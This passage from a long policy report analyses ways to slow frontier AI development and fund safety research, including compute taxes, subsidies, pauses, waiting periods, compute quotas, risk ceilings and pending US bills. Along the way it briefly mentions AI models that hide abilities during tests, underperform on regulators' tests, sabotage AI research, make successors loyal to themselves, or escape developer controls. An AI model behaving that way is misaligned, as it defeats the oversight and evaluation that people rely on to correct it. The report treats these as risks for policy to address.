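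Scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge, is harder for a funder to decide on. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two tests that researchers use for it, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capabilities research. Supporters argue that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight, so a funder who excludes it to avoid speeding up capabilities may lose research that becomes essential later. The funder could instead ask applicants to measure something other than correct answers, such as how often a method catches flaws that a model has deliberately hidden in its code.

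## Should governments tax capabilities research, subsidise safety research, or both?

In an influential economic model of clean and dirty technology, the best policy both taxes pollution and subsidises clean research. A similar argument supports combining a tax on AI compute with subsidies for safety research, although the comparison with energy is weak in places. A small tax could pay for far more safety research than governments fund today, but it would barely slow capabilities research. A tax high enough to slow it significantly could make AI less safe if it also made safety research more expensive.

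### What energy policy suggests

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy that can use dirty or clean inputs, such as electricity from coal or from wind. Scientists work to improve whichever technology is more profitable. Dirty technology starts ahead and has more customers, so it attracts more research and its lead grows. If the government does nothing, pollution eventually causes a disaster.

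Suppose an inventor earns 1% of a year's sales in the industry she invents for. If dirty energy sales are $400 billion a year and clean energy sales are $100 billion, she can earn $4 billion from a dirty invention or $1 billion from a clean one. A subsidy of slightly more than $3 billion would make her choose clean energy. As other inventors do the same, clean technology improves and its sales grow. Once they exceed dirty energy sales, she will choose clean energy without a subsidy.

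A temporary policy like this works only if clean energy can easily replace dirty energy. If replacing it is harder, the government has to intervene permanently. If the two are complements, so that using more of one means using more of the other, only an end to economic growth prevents the disaster. Delay makes the problem worse because dirty technology's lead keeps growing.

A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be higher than today's emissions justify, so people would pay more than necessary for energy. A research subsidy alone would do little about today's emissions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore combine a moderate carbon tax with direct support for clean research.

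Car makers' patents suggest that prices redirect research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues studied patents from 80 countries and found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, invented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before.

Subsidising safety research differs from subsidising clean energy because a household can buy wind power instead of coal power, but nobody can buy interpretability research instead of a chatbot. Safety research is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney. Companies that have switched to cheap wind power will keep using it after the subsidies end, but a lab may stop working on rare catastrophes once nobody pays for it, so subsidies for safety research may have to be permanent.

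Governments also know how much carbon dioxide a litre of petrol releases, while nobody knows how much danger an hour of computing adds.

A tax on compute could even encourage some capabilities research. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found air conditioners became more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. If compute became more expensive, labs would have a similar reason to look for algorithms that need less of it. Saving fuel reduces pollution, but better algorithms are one of the main ways to make AI more capable.

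### Will dearer compute make labs safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a closer model of AI development. Competing labs buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. If a lab uses *x* units for performance and *y* units for safety, then

performance: *p* = *B* × *x*ᵝ

safety: *s* = *A* × *y*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

Here *s* is the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster. If *s* is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab's safety and performance work is. The exponents measure how strongly results respond:

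- If a lab uses 1% more compute for safety, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by about α%.
- If it uses 1% more compute for performance, its performance rises by about β%.
- If its performance rises by 1% and it does no extra safety work, its odds fall by about θ%.

A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all labs. Two equally capable labs each have a 50% chance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every lab loses *d* if there is one. If compute costs *r* per unit, a lab with a chance *q* of winning expects to gain

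σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*)

where σ is the probability that no lab causes a disaster. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause one, so two labs that are each 80% safe have a combined σ of only 64%. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

Their main result concerns identical labs that all pay the same price for compute. Raising that price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. If θ is lower than α/β, a tax on compute reduces safety because labs cut back on useful safety work.

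Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a lab's odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1. If the lab doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With θ at 1.5, this factor is 0.84, and the probability of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to 77%. With θ at 0.5, the factor is 1.19, and the probability rises to 83%. A tax that made the lab halve all its compute would raise the probability when θ is 1.5 and lower it when θ is 0.5.

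This calculation covers only the production of safety and performance, and assumes that the lab changes both uses of compute by the same proportion. Real labs would choose a new balance between the two uses and react to each other. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the point at which no lab gains by changing its plans. They checked their claims for many combinations of parameter values but didn't prove them.

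The same equations show why it matters which compute a government taxes. The table uses the example above and again leaves out how competing labs would react.

| Change in the lab's compute | Probability of safety if θ = 0.5 | Probability of safety if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 80% |
| Half as much for everything | 77% | 83% |
| Half as much for performance | 83% | 87% |
| Twice as much for safety | 85% | 85% |
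| Half as much for performance and twice as much for safety | 87% | 90% |

Taxing all compute is risky because whether it helps depends on the value of θ. Taxing only the compute used for performance helps in both columns, and adding a subsidy for safety compute helps more. But a lab can use the same chips for either purpose, so it could move its existing safety work to subsidised chips and use its own for performance. To prevent this, the government would need to know how much safety work the lab would have done without the subsidy, and auditors would have to check how it used the rest of its compute.

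Nobody seems to know the value of θ for catastrophic risks. θ may be low, or even negative, where customers won't buy an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues mention a study in which chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as models grew, which would fit a low θ. But chatbots that refuse more harmful requests aren't necessarily easier to control once they surpass human experts.

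The model also assumes that labs make all their decisions at once, so it leaves out the extra years a tax could give safety researchers. If those years are valuable, a compute tax could be worthwhile even when θ is below the threshold.

### Helping the most cautious lab can backfire

In the model, a government that gives cheap compute to the most safety-conscious lab often makes a disaster more likely. A modest subsidy improves that lab's chances in the race, and its rival responds by moving compute from safety to performance. The cautious lab may not be able to do enough extra safety work to make up for this.

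Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one lab expected a disaster to do it twice as much harm as its rival expected to suffer, and a subsidy halved the price of compute for one of them. For many combinations of parameter values, subsidising the less cautious lab was safer than subsidising the cautious one. The less cautious lab was under less pressure to cut corners when it had a lead, and the cautious lab was reluctant to cut them even when it fell behind.

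In the model, a large enough subsidy to any single lab can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes, provided that labs lose something in a disaster. The subsidy puts the lab so far ahead that it gains little from more performance, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. For example, if two labs have equal performance and one improves by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%. If it already has nine times its rival's performance, the same improvement raises its chance only from 90% to 90.8%.

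That result assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A real lab can earn more by making its model more capable, even without serious competitors, so it might spend the subsidy on capabilities research. The cost would also be enormous, since Amazon's planned investment for 2026 was about 50 times the federal AI research budget. Giving one company such a lead would create other dangers, because that company would control the most powerful AI systems.

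A lab can also be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is almost effortless, helping the cautious lab is better, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs disagree only slightly about how hard safety is, helping the less cautious one can again be safer.

A government rarely knows enough about the labs to predict which of these effects will dominate. It would do better to offer cheap compute to any lab that commits to a certain level of safety, an idea that Jensen and colleagues leave for future research. The subsidy would reward safety work, and auditors could check whether the lab had kept its commitment.

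### What if nobody knows which research is harmful?

The AI equivalent of a wind farm would be a safer kind of AI that does the same jobs. Governments have influenced choices between technologies before, sometimes by accident. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts how light-water nuclear reactors became dominant after developers chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. By the time people worried about safety, heavy-water reactors had fallen far behind.

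Gans's model shows that funding several kinds of AI as a safeguard against harm can be a mistake. In the model, two technologies compete, and people find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Suppose each advance in the leading technology is worth $100 billion, and any harm would cost $150 billion. A harmful technology does more damage than good after one advance, but its benefits exceed the harm after two. More research on the leading technology can therefore be a better safeguard than research on its rival.

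Gans concludes that banning a technology or research on it in advance can be very costly. He prefers making developers pay for the damage they cause. In his model, legal liability does better than a tax because it leads developers to take possible damage into account before anyone knows whether it will happen.

His argument is more convincing for moderate harms than for catastrophes. In his model, the harm is never greater than the value of two advances, and people can abandon a technology once they discover that it is harmful. Both assumptions may be false for an AI system that escapes human control, and a court couldn't collect enough damages afterwards. Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes, would make labs pay something before any harm occurred, but only if insurers could estimate the risk.

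Developers also disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) says that Guerreiro and others (2023) showed that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. For example, two labs could each gain $1 billion by releasing a model. If the release goes wrong, the lab loses $5 billion and the public loses much more.

| | Cautious lab | Confident lab |
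|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of failure | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Expected gain without a tax | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Expected gain with a tax of $0.7 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The tax stops the cautious lab and leaves the market to the one that is confident its work is safe. If the cautious lab is right about the risk, the government has stopped the wrong company. Liability has a similar weakness, since a confident lab doesn't expect to pay damages.

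### What should a government tax?

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes of AI taxes: discouraging harmful activity, sharing out the costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Many current proposals have little to do with slowing research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. This tax wouldn't make a lab's next training run more expensive. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that tax could affect training.

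Another popular idea is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies often charge by the token, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing them a percentage of their token sales to final users. The tax is meant to make up for lost wage taxes if AI takes people's jobs. It is designed to avoid discouraging AI development, and would even exempt AI services that one business sells to another.

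A token tax would be a poor way to slow capabilities research, because labs would pay nothing on the tokens their own researchers use and training would remain untaxed. The tax might reduce the revenue that pays for research, but it could also free compute for training if customers bought less.

| What the government taxes | Does it make training dearer? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
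| Tokens sold to users | No | Customers run models on their own computers |
| Rented compute | Only if the lab rents | Build its own data centres |
| All compute, rented or owned | Yes | Train abroad or use more efficient algorithms |
| Electricity for data centres | Yes | Move abroad or use more efficient chips |
| Unusually high profits | Not directly | Report the profits in another country |

Irwin and colleagues object to a compute tax because a company that finds a way to do the same work with half the compute would pay half the tax. This objection matters if the goal is to tax the value AI produces. For a government that wants to slow research, the bigger problem is that the tax rewards companies for finding ways to do the same work with less compute.

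Defining the tax base is difficult. A tax on all data centres would also make weather forecasts and video streaming more expensive. If the government taxed only "AI", companies would relabel their work. A threshold based on model size would encourage developers to stay just below it. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing firms that advertise their products as AI. That might work for small companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but a frontier lab could still argue that much of its computing was for something else.

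Governments could tax all large-scale compute and refund the tax on safety research, but someone would have to decide which work qualified, as with tax breaks reserved for safety research. Alternatively, a lab could pay less tax if its models did well on safety tests. But Ren and colleagues found that many such tests mostly measure general ability, so the discount could reward capabilities research.

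### How much money would safety research need?

Even a 1% tax on the roughly $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 would raise about $7 billion, more than the federal AI research budget. If labs reduced their purchases in proportion to the higher price, the tax would slow capabilities research by at most 1%.

Jones (2025) studies how much society should spend to reduce the risks of AI and, by Gan's account, ends with the question of whether a tax on the chips used for AI should pay for safety research. The answer depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, lowering its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $10 billion, which would justify a $7 billion programme. Because researchers are scarce, a government might still have to increase spending gradually while universities trained more people.

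Gan's own model compares taking the compute that safety research needs from customers with taking it from capabilities research. It covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. At the start, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Taking compute from capabilities research delays both better models and the day when the lab finishes its research and can use those chips to serve customers.

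If customers can use the freed chips immediately, this delay is expensive and it is better to take compute from customers, unless the lab uses more than 64% of its compute for research. Otherwise, it is cheaper to take compute from capabilities research. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so capabilities research would be the cheaper source for that lab.

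In the example, a lab that gives up 11.5% of customer services during the takeoff period reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. The lab does most of the extra safety work early, and capabilities arrive on their original dates. If the lab also cut capabilities research, with the same loss of customer services, the risk would fall by less than one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how much safety work more compute would produce. But they suggest that a tax on AI services could help, even without slowing capabilities, if it led labs to serve fewer customers and do more safety research.

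Subsidies to prevent everyday AI failures should probably go more to the companies that build models than to those that use them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Suppose better safety training costs the provider $10 million and saves five customers $3 million each. If the provider can charge them for only half of these savings, it would earn $7.5 million from the training, so it doesn't do it. A subsidy of slightly more than $2.5 million would change its decision.

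In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard also increases investment, but a strict one lowers profits and can drive the provider out of the market. The model covers errors such as toxic language or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes, which companies have less reason to pay to prevent.

### Would labs leave, or just pay?

A country that taxes compute may lose data centres to countries that don't. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could also move their patents and profits abroad, leaving the country with less tax revenue and less influence over the labs. A token tax is harder to escape because the government collects it where the customer lives. But taxing foreign AI companies may provoke retaliation. The United States threatened European countries with tariffs over their taxes on digital services.

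In an early version of the clean-energy model, however, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone might prevent a global disaster if clean energy was a close enough substitute for dirty energy. A similar result for AI would require safety methods cheap or useful enough for foreign labs to adopt voluntarily. Subsidies could help develop such methods, whereas a tax on domestic compute might only move the most dangerous research abroad.

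Critics also say that companies will treat a tax as a fee and carry on. Taxes on ordinary pollution are partly meant to allow this, since a factory should be able to pollute if the benefit exceeds the damage. But a tax is a poor way to deal with an irreversible catastrophe, because the revenue can't undo it.

The tax needed to slow research depends on how much labs cut their purchases of compute when the price rises. If a 1% rise in price reduces a lab's purchases by 1%, a 100% tax would halve them. If the same rise reduces purchases by only 0.2%, the price would have to rise to 32 times its original level to halve them. These figures assume that chip makers don't lower their prices. In the short run they probably would, and the tax would then reduce chip makers' profits more than it reduced AI research.

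In the United States, a modest compute tax that paid for safety research might be easier to enact than a limit on training. Congress can pass many tax laws with a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate. But a government that needs to be sure of a large slowdown would have to limit the research directly, because it can't predict how much tax labs are willing to pay.

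## Which rules would slow frontier development directly?

A government could slow frontier labs directly by pausing their work on new models, limiting the compute they use for research, or keeping their newest models from helping to build the next ones. A pause would slow capabilities research most, but the one before Congress could also stop many safety experiments. The other two limits would spare more safety research, but only if inspectors could see much of what goes on inside the labs. By the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted none of these rules.

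### A pause above a compute threshold

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

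According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behavior.

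The threshold is low by the standards of 2026. An NVIDIA H100, a chip that labs bought in large numbers from 2023, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. Meta used roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024 for anyone to download. The pause would therefore cover some of the models that university researchers experiment on, as well as those at the frontier.

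This matters because much safety research involves changing a model. Researchers train models to deceive people in order to practise detecting deception. They remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or train it to resist a newly discovered jailbreak. They fine-tune models to check whether the models hide abilities during tests. Unless the bill exempts safety research, the pause would stop all of this work on covered models. The sponsors' press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions no such exemption. Researchers could still test unmodified models, study what goes on inside them, and experiment on smaller ones.

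Under the bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands. But until the department exists, a company that found a dangerous fault in a widely used model might not be allowed to retrain the model to fix it. The pause could also last much longer than the bill's sponsors intend if a president or Senate refused to fill the department's posts. A narrow exemption for safety work would prevent much of this harm, although labs could abuse it by labelling other training runs as safety work, as they could with a tax break for safety research.

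People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, others could be banned from the industry for ten years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A company could still stay just below the threshold and use better algorithms to get more from the same number of operations. It could also improve the software around a released model, such as the tools that let it plan, search and run code, without changing the model itself. According to the press release, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, which might make it harder to move training abroad.

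The ban on superintelligence has a different problem, because nobody has a precise test for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined it to include any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale. The later press release describes AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and a strict regulator might apply this to today's coding models. Casar would probably welcome some of that, since he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

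Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to make it a priority from "day 1".

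### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In June he had asked for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 30 November he asked for much more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

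- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, instead of only at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.
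- A much more capable new model could not help to develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its newest one, and works at 75% of that speed with the help of the previous one. During a 60-day wait it completes 45 days' worth of work, so the next model arrives 15 days late. If *w* is the length of the wait and *v* is the lab's relative speed with the older model, then

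delay = *w* × (1 − *v*)

as long as the lab doesn't finish the next model before the wait ends.

| Speed with the older model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 20% | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule slows development only a little while new models are slightly better researchers than old ones, but much more once each model greatly speeds up the work, which is when recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The previous model would also provide some of that help, so the first row of the table is probably closer to the situation in late 2026.

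Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which also exempts safety work. On the figures above, this would delay its next model by only a few days. But Amodei's argument doesn't depend entirely on delay. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it also gives people time to study a model before that model helps build its successor.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A lab that produced a new model every four months would have to work with one that was two or three generations old. This would postpone the moment when a model used for research is capable enough to sabotage it, or to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. The public would usually get to use a model before the lab used it for its own research, so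 outsiders would have more time to find its faults. The AI Futures Project also hopes to win over people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since they should expect the rule to slow progress only slightly.

Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A lab might also avoid a rule about "much more capable" models by improving its models in small steps. The exemption for safety is the easiest part to abuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is safety work under its 14-day rule. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. Without the exemptions, safety researchers would lose access to the newest models, which could badly hurt their work if AI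 came to do most research.

Amodei's last principle would avoid caps on compute, which labs can partly offset with better algorithms. But a regulator can't measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. To block its training, officials would need to predict its capabilities or test it repeatedly during training. They would also need to measure whether safety had kept up, and Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks are unsuitable for this. Amodei would leave the specific capability levels to a qualified agency.

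### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

A government could regulate what labs do with their chips instead of regulating models. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause that requires labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Labs could keep earning money from existing models but couldn't train new ones. They might prepare by generating training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project considers the pause a stopgap. Like the Sanders bill, such a pause would leave little room for safety research that needs a lab's compute, unless regulators made an exception.

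Its longer-term option would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. The table shows how the rule would change the use of each 100 units of compute at the lab in Gan's model, if compute used for safety is again a fifth as useful for capabilities:

| | Before | Under the rule |
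|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 25 |
| Capabilities research | 50 | 5 |
| Capabilities research, including spillovers from safety | 51 | 10 |

The lab would have five times as much compute for safety and about 80% less for capabilities. No other proposal shifts the balance as much. But a minimum share doesn't limit total compute. If the lab's compute doubled every year, the 10 units would grow to 51 in about two years and four months. To make the slowdown last, a government would have to raise the minimum shares or limit the growth of compute. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the shares according to how fast capabilities improve, as measured by a broad index of test results.

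A lab could also try to do research through its customers. A friendly company might buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers' use. Auditors with access similar to senior employees' would check that computing reported as customer use was really for customers. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough. Labs might also make their models do badly on the tests that regulators used to set the shares, though auditors could look for this by fine-tuning the models.

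Requiring labs to publish their results is supposed to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research, which is hard because the lab knows much more about each project than they do. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on compute to develop a training method that would earn it $30 million if kept secret. If the lab must publish the method, rivals can adopt it at once, and competition may reduce the lab's earnings from it to $5 million. The lab would then lose money by disguising capabilities research as safety research, so the auditor only has to check that the results are public.

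The incentive is weaker if rivals can't use the published method, for instance because they lack the chips or private code it requires. Publication can also be dangerous. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the lab fixes the weakness, and detailed results from biological weapons tests may never be safe to release. A regulator would need to exempt such findings and sensitive code. Labs could also meet the requirement by giving compute to non-profit safety organisations, which would help researchers who can't afford frontier-scale experiments.

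The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if labs effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators could raise the share to 25% once the publication rules seemed to work.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if it could work. Several independent assessors would have the same access as employees at each lab and would estimate the chance that the lab's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. Regulators would combine the estimates, and a lab whose risk was too high would have to reduce it.

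Such a lab could slow down, monitor its models more closely, withdraw one that had misbehaved, or switch to a less efficient design that people understand better. This approach would reward useful safety work that a compute rule leaves out, and would allow fast progress when it was safe. A rule that sets a fixed share of compute, by contrast, adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak.

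As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling averaging about 1% per lab per month. It acknowledges how high this is, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three labs each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

If development took 30 months instead, the total risk would be 60%. A monthly ceiling can therefore permit more total risk when development takes longer, so regulators would have to lower it as they extended the schedule. To keep the total at 42% over 30 months, the ceiling would need to be about 0.6%.

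Nobody can estimate these risks as precisely as the figures imply. No assessor can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, and two competent assessors might differ by a factor of ten. Labs would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Breaches of a compute rule are easier to prove, and the same percentages apply to everyone. Under the risk-based system, labs might also neglect safety research with a distant payoff, because they get credit only for reducing their risk in the near future.

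### Limits on data centres

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would limit compute by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Such a ban is easy to check, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But it would take effect slowly, and it would restrict construction rather than research. Labs would keep their existing data centres and could replace old chips with faster ones. They could also move chips from serving customers to research. For example, a lab with 100 units of compute, 50 for capabilities research and 45 for customers, could move 20 from customers to capabilities research, raising that research to 70 units without building anything.

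A construction ban, like a tax on all compute, could lead labs to cut back on useful safety work. University researchers who rent chips would have to compete with companies for a fixed supply. If only one state or country limited construction, developers would build elsewhere.

### Emergency powers and voluntary promises

Other measures would let the government intervene in an emergency without slowing labs in normal times. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A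 rule like this wouldn't affect most safety research, but the government might intervene too late if a dangerous model could act within hours.

A bill reported in October sets a higher bar for intervention. According to Iran's Mehr News Agency, relaying Reuters and Politico, there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's controls. Independent assessors who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no official could suspend development alone.

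| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent reviews and emergency suspension | In a House committee; Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in the House in July |
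| Stop Rogue AI Act | Official guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | No new data centres until Congress passes safeguards | In a Senate committee since March |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September; voluntary |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

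The FRONTIER Act is part of a larger package that would ban states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the federal government would take over frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois. If the federal rules were weaker than the state ones, the package could reduce oversight. Obernolte hoped to combine the package's bills for a vote in December, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

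The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. An executive order in June created a process for labs to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, and a lab could meet all its commitments without delaying any models.

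### Are the labs writing their own rules?

Some critics see Amodei's proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil. He argues that only big labs can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the rules would keep new competitors from joining those already at the frontier. He also objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

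How much the rules would protect the leaders depends on their design. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so a start-up would have to comply only when it reached the frontier. A waiting period might help challengers, because a company outside the rule could use its newest model immediately while the leaders waited. A limit on compute shares would favour the leaders more. If every lab could use at most 5% of its compute for capabilities research, a lab with 1,000 units could use 50 and a rival with 200 could use 10. The rival could no longer make up for its smaller size by using a larger share for research.

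According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both. But Anthropic told Reuters that the October bill reflected proposals it had made earlier in the year. That bill lets labs pay their own assessors, provided the payment doesn't depend on the verdict. An assessor who hopes for repeat business may still be reluctant to give bad news.

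Le Pogam's worry about officials seems stronger than his worry about lawyers. It applies most to rules that depend on judgement, such as a risk ceiling or a power to block "unacceptable" models. Compute shares and waiting periods leave officials less discretion, though someone still has to decide what counts as research.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles he discusses but doubts they would have much effect. He expects companies to find ways around the risk reports, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

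Anthropic's slowdown shows why outside access matters. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside saw the original date or can check the new one. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic also began selling new models in September and November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

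### Preparing to regulate before restricting anything

A government that isn't ready to slow the labs could still acquire the means to do it later. This approach, sometimes called radical optionality, appeals to people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, because the government can postpone burdensome restrictions until it has better evidence. It also fits what the employees asked for in *Pacing the Frontier*.

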